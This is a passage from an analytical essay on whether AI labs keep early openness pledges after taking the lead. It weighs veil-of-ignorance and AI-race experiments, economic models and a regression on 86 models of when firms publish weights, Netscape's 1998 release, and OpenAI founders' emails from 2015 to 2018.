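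Participants also explained their choices in their own words. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in what they chose before knowing their position, and their attitude to risk accounted for about 6.5%. People should be more likely to keep a rule when their position changes if they chose it for its fairness rather than as insurance. But the 51% figure probably overstates the role of fairness, because people gave their reasons after choosing, and those who have just helped the worst-off are likely to call their choice fair.

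### Imagining ignorance

Other experimenters ask people to imagine not knowing who they are. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) ran seven such experiments with 6,261 participants in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. In one, participants chose where a real $200 donation went. Huang explained in Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) that some of them first imagined having a one-in-three chance of being an American whom the money would cure of blindness, and a two-in-three chance of being an Indian whom it would help. These participants were more likely to give the money to the Indian charity.

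In this experiment, participants who didn't know their position favoured the option that helped more people, while those in the harvesting game favoured the worst-off and accepted a lower total. So not knowing their position doesn't lead people to one rule, and their choice depends on the alternatives. Neither experiment shows that labs that don't know their future rank would choose openness.

The team later tried the method on a question where participants' own interests differed. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (2021), Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked participants whether a doctor may give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who arrived moments earlier. Some participants first imagined having an even chance of being either patient. In the first study, 66% of them approved of saving the younger patient, compared with 53% of those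 who went straight to the question. The team then repeated the study exactly, with 1,256 usable participants, and found 61% and 53%.

The shift came from the older participants, even though they knew their real age throughout. Among people under 31, the exercise made little difference (62% approved with it and 66% without). Among those aged 60 or over, approval rose from 33% to 62%. That older group had only 110 people, and the team had excluded everyone who failed a comprehension check, which happened more often after the harder veil exercise. With those people included, the older group's approval still rose from 33% to 55%. Imagining that they don't know their position can evidently lead people to set aside a known interest for a few minutes, at least when they aren't at risk of losing a ventilator themselves.

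### A race in which players see who is ahead

Unlike the people above, participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) competed with each other. They were strangers paired online as rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid 1.4 units more that round whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2.

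Every Unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. A winner who always chose Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group. Where that chance was 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance. A player who lost the race faced no setback.

With that 60% maximum, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 27. But a player who always chose Safe against an Unsafe rival could expect only about 5. Both players would therefore have gained from a binding promise to choose Safe, but they had no way to make one in the game.

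Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and their main regressions used 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The results supported neither of their two preregistered hypotheses. They expected players to be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected players' appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but found no significant link.

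The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which was significantly more often in a simple comparison but not in the regressions. The groups also differed in nationality, as 67 of the 97 players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60% group.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes players less safe, comes from an exploratory analysis that the pair ran after these failures. They report two full regression models, one of which also accounts for each player's first move. Being one step further ahead is associated with 21% lower odds of choosing Unsafe in the model without the first move (coefficient -0.238, p = 0.113) and 26% lower odds in the model with it (coefficient -0.296, p = 0.048). Only the second result passes the usual 0.05 threshold, and it does so narrowly.

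The two coefficients apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The models let the effect of position vary with the players' moves in that round, and adding the published coefficients gives the effect in the other cases.

| Moves in the previous round | Change in odds of Unsafe per step ahead, without first move | With first move |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | -21% | -26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | -4% | -8% |
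| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +23% | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +28% | +23% |

A player who had just chosen Unsafe was, if anything, more likely to do so again when ahead. The headline pattern applies only when both players had chosen Safe, which can have happened in fewer than half of the rounds because players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. In the simpler model, which gives position a single effect, the coefficient is slightly positive (0.106, p below 0.1). These results are hard to interpret partly because Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so a habitually reckless player will tend to be ahead and also choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions show associations and can't isolate causes, so "drives" is too strong a word for their title.

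The rival's last move is a better predictor of a player's next choice. In the two full models, a player who had just chosen Safe had 90% and 83% higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.001 and 0.002). This link weakens in a model that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the game (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057).

If trailing players were more reckless, the payoffs alone could explain it, without any fear of falling behind. A player who is certain to lose earns 1.4 extra units from each Unsafe move and risks nothing, because only winners can suffer a setback. For a player who is certain to win a nine-round race with a 60% maximum chance of a setback, each Unsafe move earns the same 1.4 units but adds almost 7 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100. Real trailing developers don't have this protection, since a dangerous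 AI system can do harm whether or not its developer is winning.

### Do early choices last?

The findings of the harvesting studies and the race differ less than they seem to. The harvesting studies suggest that people stick to choices they made before they knew their position, but a third of those who chose the worst-off principle in ignorance gave it up when it put them at a disadvantage. The race suggests that conduct changes with position, but early choices lasted to some extent. Players made their first move while level, and those who started with Unsafe had about 24% higher odds of choosing it later, after allowing for position and previous moves, though this result is only borderline significant.

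Participants in the two experiments also faced different temptations. Harvesting participants who moved to a dense field had to decide whether to keep helping others at their own expense, as a leading lab must if it has promised openness. Participants in the race were tempted to cut corners. If the exploratory result is right, this temptation was strongest for the player behind, and a leader could more easily be careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model has the same pattern, with the leader's safety rising with its margin. Taking the lead could therefore make an openness pledge harder to keep and a restraint pledge easier. If a lab closed its models after taking the lead, that would be weak evidence that it would also drop a promise to pause.

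The two experiments also measured different things, since one asked for a principle that a machine would carry out and the other recorded a player's own moves against a rival who could respond. Someone might sincerely endorse restraint and still choose Unsafe after watching a rival do so. No experiment here had people make a promise before a race and then checked whether they kept it once they knew who was ahead.

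### From players to companies

These experiments show that self-interest doesn't fully determine what people do once they learn their position. Some keep a rule that now disadvantages them, and they often give fairness as the reason. A founder who promised openness could therefore have meant it and still want it after taking the lead. It is less certain how common such people are, even among the public. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the harvesting researchers say they tested one narrow scenario and would like to see whether the results hold in other regions and cultures. Founders of AI labs are an unusual group, and nobody has run these experiments on them.

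Companies differ from the participants in more important ways. The harvesting participants chose again within minutes, anonymously and with at most £1.50 at stake, whereas a lab may have to keep its promise for a decade at a cost of billions. Publicity could make a lab more likely to keep its promise, since breaking it may lose the lab staff and goodwill, while no one else in the harvesting group would ever learn who had chosen the principle. On restraint, the pauses that labs announced in 2026 are more relevant than an experimental race for £2.

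The people in charge of a company also change, whereas in the experiments the same person who chose without knowing their position later decides whether to keep the choice. Investors, managers and directors who join a lab after it has taken the lead never made such a choice. They resemble the participants who knew their field from the start, only 30% of whom kept the worst-off principle once it no longer benefited them. A lab could therefore abandon its pledge even if every founder still believed in it, if the founders no longer had the deciding vote.

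## Economics of giving a model away: theory and a test on 86 models

People in an experiment may keep a costly rule because they think it fair, but a company also has to satisfy its investors. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) puts the cost of pre-training a leading language model at tens of millions of dollars, and anyone can copy published weights for almost nothing. Firms usually pay for research because they expect to be the only seller of the result for a while. Several companies have nevertheless published expensive models, and economists have suggested ways this could raise their profits. If they are right, a lab may open its models because doing so is profitable, and it may stop when that changes.

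### How a free model can pay

A company can profit from a free model if it sells a complement. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach some of its inaccessible ore and earns more from its own ore even if rivals copy the technique. Similarly, Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, describes how Google gave away TensorFlow, its software for building AI systems, which works especially smoothly with the chips that Google rents out through its cloud.

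Suppose a customer will pay up to $10 in total for a model and the computers to run it. A cloud company can charge at most $6 for the computers if the model costs $4, but up to $10 if the model is free. However, any cloud company can run a free model, so the one that paid for the training gains only if customers have a reason to prefer its computers. Amazon offers models from Meta and DeepSeek on its cloud, and so earns money from research it didn't pay for.

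Outsiders may also improve an open model, and its owner can use their improvements in its own products. Habibi looked for signs of this after Meta released its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023. The study compared the weekly activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, with that of about 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI. After the release, the researchers' activity rose by roughly 40% to 140% relative to the other group's, depending on the method and the period.

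OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after Llama, which could explain some of the increase, but the estimated increase was already 34% to 62% in the 17 days before GPT-4 came out. A bigger problem is that the researchers' activity had been growing faster than the programmers' even before Llama's release, as interest in language models surged after ChatGPT. Habibi checked for this in several ways but does not firmly claim that the release caused the increase. The study measured researchers' activity, not whether Meta gained anything from their work.

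Recruiting is another motive. Researchers build a reputation by publishing, so they prefer employers that let them publish. Bostrom thinks this matters most to the best young researchers, who gain the most from showing what they can do. This gives companies that want to hire them a self-interested reason to be open. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, mentioned recruitment as a reason to share research in a private email in 2016. But this motive explains published papers better than published weights, because researchers can build a reputation with a paper about a model that nobody else can download.

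A company may also hope that its model becomes a standard. If outside developers build tools around the model, the company can use those tools too, a reason Zuckerberg has given for opening Llama. Meta's licence for Llama 3 suits this aim because it lets companies with fewer than 700 million users use the model commercially for free, which could attract many small adopters without giving Meta's largest rivals the same rights. The licence also forbids these companies to train other language models on Llama 3's output.

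Finally, a trailing company can use a free model to deny revenue to the leader. Suppose a customer values the leader's model at $10 and the best free model at $3. The leader can charge up to $7. If a rival gives away a model that the customer values at $8, the leader can charge only $2. The rival gives up little if few people were paying for its model. This motive is hard to prove, because few companies would announce it and a free model lowers the leader's prices whatever its owner intended.

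Foster calls such motives "strategic market openness" and compares them to outsourcing. The lab gives away one valuable part of the business and keeps control of another, such as computing power or a standard. In a list of nine notable open releases up to August 2025, six developers, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published their leading models. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had published only lightweight or old ones. Like the free version of a paid app, these can draw users towards the full product.

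Not every developer on the list was seeking profit. The list includes BLOOM, as well as Falcon, a model built by a publicly funded institute in the United Arab Emirates. Seven months after Foster concluded that companies had lasting reasons to publish models, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. The study classifies motives but doesn't test them.

### Netscape opens its browser

Netscape made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s and kept its source code private. Microsoft then began giving away its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows, and Netscape lost users quickly. In January 1998, Netscape announced that its browser would be free and that it would publish the source code, which it did that March. It hoped that thousands of outside programmers would improve the browser. By then it earned most of its money from software and services for businesses, which benefited from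 a popular browser. The change came too late to keep the company independent, and AOL agreed to buy it that November. The published code later led to the Firefox browser.

Netscape kept its browser closed while it led and opened it when it fell behind, as the position hypothesis predicts for a company whose preferences haven't changed. But wanting to protect its business software, or to stop Microsoft from controlling how people used the web, would have led to the same decision. Netscape had also made no promise of openness that success might have tempted it to break.

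### When a leader opens and when it sells

Habibi formally models the choice between selling a language model and giving it away. The paper treats language models as general-purpose technologies (the "GPTs" of its title), meaning they are useful across much of the economy. Many software applications could use a language model, and some would benefit more than others. One company owns a share m of these applications and a language model that is better than the best free one. Other firms own the rest of the applications. Applications that use a model spend computing power on adapting it, which can improve the model in the next period.

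In each period, the company can publish its model or keep it closed. If it publishes, every application uses the model because it is the best and it is free. Work on all of these applications improves the model, but the company earns money only from its own applications, and it can never take the model back. If the company keeps the model closed, it can sell access to the other firms, but only its own applications improve the model. Firms that find the price too high use the free rival, and their work improves that model instead. The company compares the value of all its present and future profits under each option.

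Outsiders pay only for the company's lead over the free model. With the paper's baseline settings, the most an outsider would pay for a model that is 20% better than the free one is about four times what it would pay for a model that is 5% better. The company's own applications make only about 12% more profit in a single period with the 20% lead than with the 5% lead. As the lead grows, the income the company would give up by publishing therefore grows much faster than the income it would keep. The company publishes its model unless its lead exceeds a certain threshold, in which case it sells access.

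In the paper's simulations, the largest lead at which a company still publishes its model rises with the company's size and then falls. If all applications improve the model equally, publishing makes it improve 100 times as fast for a company that owns 1% of the applications. But such a company can use the better model in very few products, so it does better by selling access to everyone else. For a company that owns 90% of the applications, publishing makes the model improve only about 11% faster. Companies in between gain the most from publishing, because they have many products that would benefit and many outsiders who could help.

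A company that stays closed also has reason to charge less than the price that would maximize its current profit, because every customer it loses helps improve the free rival. For the same reason, a company with a large lead gains if regulation, for instance, makes the open community less productive, while one with a small lead gains from supporting that community. A leader's warning that open models are dangerous therefore serves its commercial interests, though the warning may still be sincere and correct.

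### The test on 86 models

Habibi tested the prediction about leads on 86 models from a list kept by Stanford University, comparing each model's score with that of the best open model available when it came out. The scores came from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to physics. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 out of 100. The prompt includes five solved examples before the question.

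The analysis used a linear probability model, which codes each open model as 1 and each closed model as 0, then fits a straight line that relates those values to the model's lead and the type of developer. The slope shows how much the probability of open release changes with each point of lead. A straight line can predict probabilities below 0% or above 100%, but its results are easy to read.

| Difference between models | Change in the chance of open release |
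|---|---|
| 10 more MMLU points of lead over the best open model | 10 to 11 percentage points lower |
| For-profit developer instead of another kind | 14 to 18 points lower |
| Google, Meta or Microsoft instead of another for-profit developer | 21 points higher |

The lead alone accounts for about 31% of the variation in whether developers opened their models. In the version with all the variables, being a for-profit company is associated with an 18-point lower chance of opening a model, and being Google, Meta or Microsoft with a 21-point higher chance. These effects nearly cancel out, so the three companies were about as likely as non-profit developers to open a model with a given lead, which is hard to explain by principle alone. However, the 21-point estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 3 to 39 points.

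Habibi considers this bonus consistent with the prediction about size, since large technology companies have more products that could use a language model. But even IBM, which had the most patent applications related to text generation, covered only about a quarter of the technical categories that appeared in such applications. Google, Meta and Microsoft each covered between 11% and 13%. None of them seems anywhere near large enough to lose interest in outside help, so the data don't test the other part of the prediction, that very large companies become less open.

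### Why the result is weak evidence about position

The regression measures each model's lead over open models, but a lab's competitive position depends on all its rivals. A lab could trail two closed competitors and still be far ahead of every open model. Habibi's formal model also omits closed competitors. The result therefore supports the claim that labs close models they could sell at a good price, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they close models because they have overtaken their rivals.

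The regression also compares models from different labs rather than following each lab over time. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made most of the top closed models in the data. If some labs had always been closed, others had always been open, and the closed ones happened to build better models, the regression would give much the same result even though no lab had ever changed its conduct. To rule this out, a study would have to compare each lab's decisions when its lead was large with its decisions when its lead was small. Some labs also made many of the 86 models, so the decisions aren't independent and the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones.

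Even if a lab tends to keep its models closed when they have a large lead, the lead may not be the cause. A lab that plans to sell access can raise more money and use it to build a better model. Safety concerns could also explain the pattern.

The data have other problems. The paper could include only models with an MMLU score, and its notes suggest that some of the scores are estimates. Lesser models count as much as flagships, so a company that keeps its best model closed and publishes several small ones, as Habibi notes Google did, looks mostly open. The paper dates from January 2025, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's gpt-oss models or Meta's Muse Spark.

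Later scores allow a rough check of the prediction. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lists MMLU scores for 39 models released up to December 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 84.3, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released that July, scored 84.5. Before either release, the best open model scored 79.3. Both companies therefore led open models by about 5 points, but OpenAI kept its model closed and Meta published its weights. Their business models explain this better than the size of their leads, because OpenAI earned its money by selling access and Meta earned most of its from advertising.

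In December 2024, DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored 87.2 on MMLU, a tenth of a point below the best closed model on the same list. The gap was so small that MMLU could hardly measure a lead any more, so a newer test of the prediction would need a harder benchmark. It would also need a clear rule for what counts as open. For example, Qiu and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as closed, while Foster lists it as open because companies with fewer than 100 million users may use it for free.

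### Openness as a matter of degree

In Habibi's model, a company either publishes its AI model or keeps it closed. Xu and colleagues let a developer choose how open to be, and assume its model is as good as a newcomer's. Greater openness makes it easier for a customer to adapt the developer's model, but also to switch to the newcomer's later. The customer has a reason to stay, because a firm that has used a model for a while knows how to adapt it cheaply. The strength of this effect, k, determines the developer's strategy. Xu and colleagues' formulas give the following results for one set of illustrative values.

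| Value of experience (k) | Developer's fee | Openness, as a share of the maximum | Customer's next supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.5 | 100% | Newcomer |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 22% | Same developer |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 86% | Same developer |

As k rises, the developer first switches from letting the customer leave to restricting openness to keep the customer. When experience is worth a lot, the developer cuts its fee so that the customer uses the model heavily. The customer then gains so much experience with the model that it will stay even if the developer is fairly open.

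A small change in k can therefore move a developer from complete openness to very little and back again, even though the relative quality of the two models has not changed. Habibi's model has no such effect, because the company there either has a large enough lead to sell access or does not. Xu and colleagues' result also suggests that a company with a very firm hold on its customers may open up, contrary to the expectation that strong companies stay closed. Testing this would require data on how hard it is for customers to switch, which benchmark scores don't measure.

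Qiu and colleagues also let the developer choose a degree of openness, but their developer has no competitors. It shares revenue with a specialist firm that adapts its model to a particular use. Opening the model lowers the specialist's cost of improving it, but the developer gives up part of its income in return for a better reputation. The developer has more reason to open a weak model, which earns little until someone improves it, and tends to close a strong one, which already earns well.

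In Qiu and colleagues' model, the decision to close depends on how good the AI model is in itself, whereas in Habibi's it depends on the lead over the free alternative. Suppose that every AI model, open and closed, became twice as good. Habibi's company would behave much as before, because the lead at which it closes is a roughly constant proportion of the free model's quality. Qiu and colleagues' developer would be more inclined to close. That would help explain why a company might close its models without taking the lead, as Meta did in 2026, once they were good enough to sell.

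The regression on 86 models helps with this disagreement because it included each model's score as well as its lead. After accounting for lead, it found no effect of score on the chance of open release. That favours Habibi's version only slightly, because the margin of error allows for an effect of about 6 percentage points in either direction for every 10 points of score. Qiu and colleagues' result also depends partly on their assumption that better models cost more to release openly, for example because of the need to manage safety risks. Their developer may therefore close a strong model partly for safety reasons, so it is difficult to treat their prediction as purely commercial.

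### Openness and the option to pause

These models leave out how openness affects the race between labs. Bostrom argues that if every developer has the same algorithms and code, they will differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader might then be unable to pause without losing its lead. For example, a lab might have finished a very powerful AI system but need six more months to build and test the controls that would make it safe. It can take those months if its nearest rival is a year behind, but if the rival is two months behind, it may have to choose between releasing the system without the controls and letting a less careful developer go first.

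The same applies to precautions that make a system less useful. A leader could use a safe system that ran 100 times slower than an unsafe one for a while, but only with a comfortable margin. If many developers are close to the front, it is also more likely that at least one will go ahead without precautions. As in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader can be only as cautious as its margin allows, so keeping an openness pledge can make a restraint pledge harder to keep.

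Openness also has an advantage in such a race, because it makes one company or a small group less likely to end up with all the power. Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, and Bostrom thinks it is important to anyone who wants many people's preferences to shape the future. Bostrom also argues that sharing safety methods and being open about a lab's goals are probably beneficial, while sharing source code and scientific results could make the race more dangerous.

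Bostrom's argument gives a leader a reason to close that has nothing to do with profit, but it predicts the same behaviour as Habibi's model, because in both a lab has more reason to close when it has a lead to protect. How the lab uses its lead afterwards is better evidence of its motive. A lab that closed so that it could pause should be willing to give up some of its lead for safety, for example by delaying a release its customers are waiting for, which a lab that closed to sell access would be reluctant to do.

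## OpenAI's founding promise of openness in letters and court evidence

Founders' private emails can be good evidence of their motives, especially emails written before they had a lead to protect. A lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, made many such emails public. Most date from 2015 to 2018, and the main correspondents were Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

### The wording of the public promises

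OpenAI's certificate of incorporation dates from 8 December 2015, three days before the launch. OpenAI included a copy in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's Attorney General. According to the certificate, OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing software means publishing its code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The founders committed OpenAI only to trying, and they didn't specify who would decide when openness was applicable.

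The founders worded OpenAI's certificate of incorporation much more firmly on money than on openness. It says that no private person may benefit from OpenAI's income or assets, and that if OpenAI dissolves, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government. American tax law requires clauses like these of every charity, so the contrast doesn't prove that the founders cared less about openness. But they were free to word the openness promise as they liked, and they worded it loosely.

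In the launch announcement, OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish blog posts and code as well as papers. It also promised to share its patents "if any", which required nothing of it until it had some. The announcement didn't contain the words "open source" or any hint that OpenAI expected to publish less in future.

OpenAI may have removed the word "safely" from its launch announcement. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the day after the launch, quoted OpenAI's website as wanting AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's site today, the sentence ends with "as possible". The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* also quoted the shorter wording, so both versions may have been online early on. Nothing else in the announcement suggested that safety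 might limit sharing, so keeping the word would have helped OpenAI's later defence.

OpenAI made firmer promises in September 2016, when it asked the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to exempt it from tax as a charity. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the IRS that it would make its research freely available, regularly release results on its website and share its software under open source licences. It called this sharing "central to the mission" and said it had no plans to develop commercial products. It also intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. This is compatible with the other promises, since an owner can let everyone use its work for free, but it also allows the owner to publish one program and keep the next one private.

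### How the founders judged their chances

In May 2015 Altman, then the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a project whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk particularly feared DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because he believed its philosophy was to have one mind rule the world.

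Hiring was the founders' most immediate problem. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000, to $275,000. Two months later, Brockman told Musk that new recruits were getting $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000. One candidate earning $800,000 a year at Facebook was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut.

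This resembles the invented lab whose researchers accept less money because it publishes. But it is unclear from the emails how much of the pay cut openness could explain. Recruits may have cared more about the mission, or about working with Sutskever. Altman reported recruits saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side, which could refer to any of OpenAI's principles.

The founders' views of their position changed over the next three years, and they didn't always agree.

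| Date | Writer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Musk, to the new staff | Rivals have far more people and resources, but he likes OpenAI's odds |
| February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind's chance of building a true "deep mind" will probably pass 10% within two to three years |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | With enough money, OpenAI has a real chance of shaping how AGI begins |
| January 2018 | Musk | OpenAI is certain to fail against Google without drastic change |
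| January 2018 | Brockman | OpenAI compares well with its rivals on major demonstrations |
| December 2018 | Musk | Without drastic change, OpenAI has a 0% chance of being relevant next to Google |

The founders therefore knew from the start that they trailed in money and staff. By 2017 they also had an estimate of the gap in hardware. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever guessed that Google Brain, a Google research team, had around 100,000 of the graphics chips used to train models, compared with OpenAI's 600. He explained that researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, so small labs could no longer keep up with large ones by having better ideas.

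The founders didn't know whether they could win anyway. For the invented lab, a pledge of openness was worth making with a 5% chance of leading but not with a 50% chance. Musk's private estimates from 2018 are below 5%, but his earlier emails don't give OpenAI's chances as a number. His cheerful message to the new staff is poor evidence of what he believed, since he was trying to motivate them.

Brockman and Sutskever were more hopeful, but in September 2017 they admitted to Musk and Altman that they hadn't seriously considered the implications of success because doing so had "seemed so hubristic". Although they were writing about who would control OpenAI, not about publishing, they probably hadn't worked out what a leading lab would give up by being open either. The pledge may therefore have seemed easy to make, without any calculation on their part.

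The same email contains an argument close to the position hypothesis. Musk had said he didn't want to control AGI, but Brockman and Sutskever feared he would keep absolute control as the company approached it, "despite current intent to the contrary". They wanted a structure that would make this impossible. Nobody in the published emails applies this reasoning to the promise of openness.

### The exchange of 2 January 2016

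Three weeks after the launch, an acquaintance whose name OpenAI blacked out warned Musk that open-sourcing AI wouldn't solve the safety problem and might make it worse. The acquaintance recommended *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay the blogger Scott Alexander had published the previous month, which argued that publishing everything would give careless developers the same tools as careful ones. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. Sutskever replied to all of them 48 minutes later.

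Sutskever began with the essay's main scenario, a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves so quickly that nobody has time to react. If that happens and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, he wrote, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had an overwhelming amount of hardware. He wrote that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". The "Open" in OpenAI's name, he said, meant that everyone should benefit from AI after someone had built it, and "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

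Safety is the clearest motive for secrecy in this email. Sutskever was answering a safety objection, and he described a specific way publishing could cause harm. But his reading of "Open" in OpenAI's name allows more secrecy than that danger requires. Under it, a lab could keep a harmless discovery secret for commercial reasons, as long as everyone eventually benefited from AI.

Recruiting is the only reason he gave for sharing. He didn't mention the public case for OpenAI, which was that openness would benefit other scientists and keep power from one company. But he was replying quickly to colleagues who already knew that case, so leaving it out doesn't mean he had stopped believing in it. In his bracketed remark, he may also have meant that recruiting was a reason to share everything, when sharing most things would have been enough for the mission.

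The email offers less direct support for the position hypothesis. Sutskever mentioned neither Google nor profit, and he didn't suggest that OpenAI should become less open because it was winning. He wrote "as we get closer to building AI", where "we" could mean OpenAI or humanity. If he meant humanity, OpenAI should become less open as the field advances, even if it trails. If he meant OpenAI, it would become less open as it neared the front. Position also matters indirectly, because openness helps a lab recruit mainly while the lab is little known. A lab that followed Sutskever's advice could therefore appear to have become less open because it led, even if his reasons were safety and hiring.

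The email shows that at least one of OpenAI's founders expected from the beginning that it would eventually share less. This weakens one explanation of its later secrecy, that the founders wanted lasting openness in 2015 and then changed their minds.

It is less clear what Musk agreed to. In a March post, OpenAI (2024) cited his "Yup" as proof that he knew the mission didn't imply open-sourcing AGI. That is a fair reading, but his reply is weaker evidence that he would have accepted secrecy about models far short of AGI. The post's main text also ends the quotation before the remark about recruitment, though OpenAI attached the fuller email, and a transcript of the attachments by the GitHub user sdan (2024) includes the remark. The published emails include no reply from Altman or Brockman.

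### Openness as a gift to Google

By 2018 there was another argument for being less open. On 31 January, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading machine-learning conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure.

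In another email that night, Karpathy argued that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and called Karpathy "exactly right".

Karpathy's argument conflicts with the simple version of the position hypothesis, in which a trailing lab has few secrets worth protecting. An idea from a lab with 600 chips may be worth far more to a company with 100,000, so a lab that trails badly can have good reason to keep its ideas private. But Karpathy had an interest in the matter, since he went on to recommend attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his employer. His argument is also about research ideas and may apply less to finished models that a leader has already surpassed.

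Brockman replied to Musk the same evening with a different plan. He called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. To keep it, he argued, OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit, work harder on safety, and "be perceived as a place that provides public good to the research community". He also wanted OpenAI's example to keep other labs open, which would be good for the world but would also suit a trailing lab. The word "perceived" makes his plan look like image management, but Brockman was trying to keep Musk as a major donor and may have chosen arguments he thought would appeal to him.

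In the same email, he defended OpenAI's small number of conference papers by saying, "We don't encourage paper writing". Two years earlier, its launch announcement had encouraged papers, blog posts and code. OpenAI may just have come to prefer blog posts and code, but its enthusiasm for papers had evidently faded while Musk thought it was losing badly, so taking the lead can't explain that change.

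The founders had also begun to worry about theft. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He suggested this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and later into a government project. Fear of theft could also justify secrecy, but neither of them mentioned publishing.

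Money is the main subject of the emails from 2017 and 2018, because the founders had concluded that they would eventually need billions of dollars a year for computing. In the published emails, they explain why they wanted a for-profit company, but nobody argues that OpenAI must stop publishing to attract investors or sell access. If that was the main reason for its later secrecy, the founders either decided it after 2018 or discussed it outside these emails.

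### A promise or a passing tactic?

Musk's lawyers and many critics of OpenAI treat its early statements as a promise to donors and the public. In return, donors other than Musk gave the non-profit more than $90 million by OpenAI's count, recruits accepted lower pay, and the IRS granted a tax exemption. OpenAI made its firmest statements to the IRS eight months after Sutskever told the other founders that he expected the lab to become less open.

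Critics can also point to the difference between Musk's public and private positions. At the launch, The Kurzweil Library reported, he argued that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. A few weeks later he privately agreed that sharing would eventually become dangerous. If openness was partly a recruiting tactic that was expected to end, recruits and donors had a reasonable interest in knowing that, and the announcement didn't tell them.

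OpenAI did give the public some warning that it might close, contrary to the stronger complaint against it. In March 2016, Brockman showed Musk his proposed answer to questions from a *Wired* fact-checker. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term it "might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk approved the answer, and Brockman was clearly willing to see it in print. OpenAI's early mission page and 2018 Charter contained similar warnings.

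These warnings were milder than Sutskever's email. Brockman wrote that OpenAI *might* delay sharing something dangerous, whereas Sutskever wrote that it *would* make sense to become less open and that it was fine not to share the science. OpenAI publicly disclosed that it might become less open for safety reasons, but not that its research director already expected it to, or that he valued openness partly for hiring. The public learned both facts from the email in 2024, long after OpenAI had stopped publishing its best models.

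Other evidence suggests that openness was more than a tactic. In June 2015, before OpenAI had any staff, Altman proposed to Musk that they keep discussing which work to open-source. In November he planned bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. He was writing privately to a fellow founder, so he had no recruits to impress. Safety limits were therefore part of the idea before openness became useful for hiring, and OpenAI did not invent them as an excuse once it was ahead.

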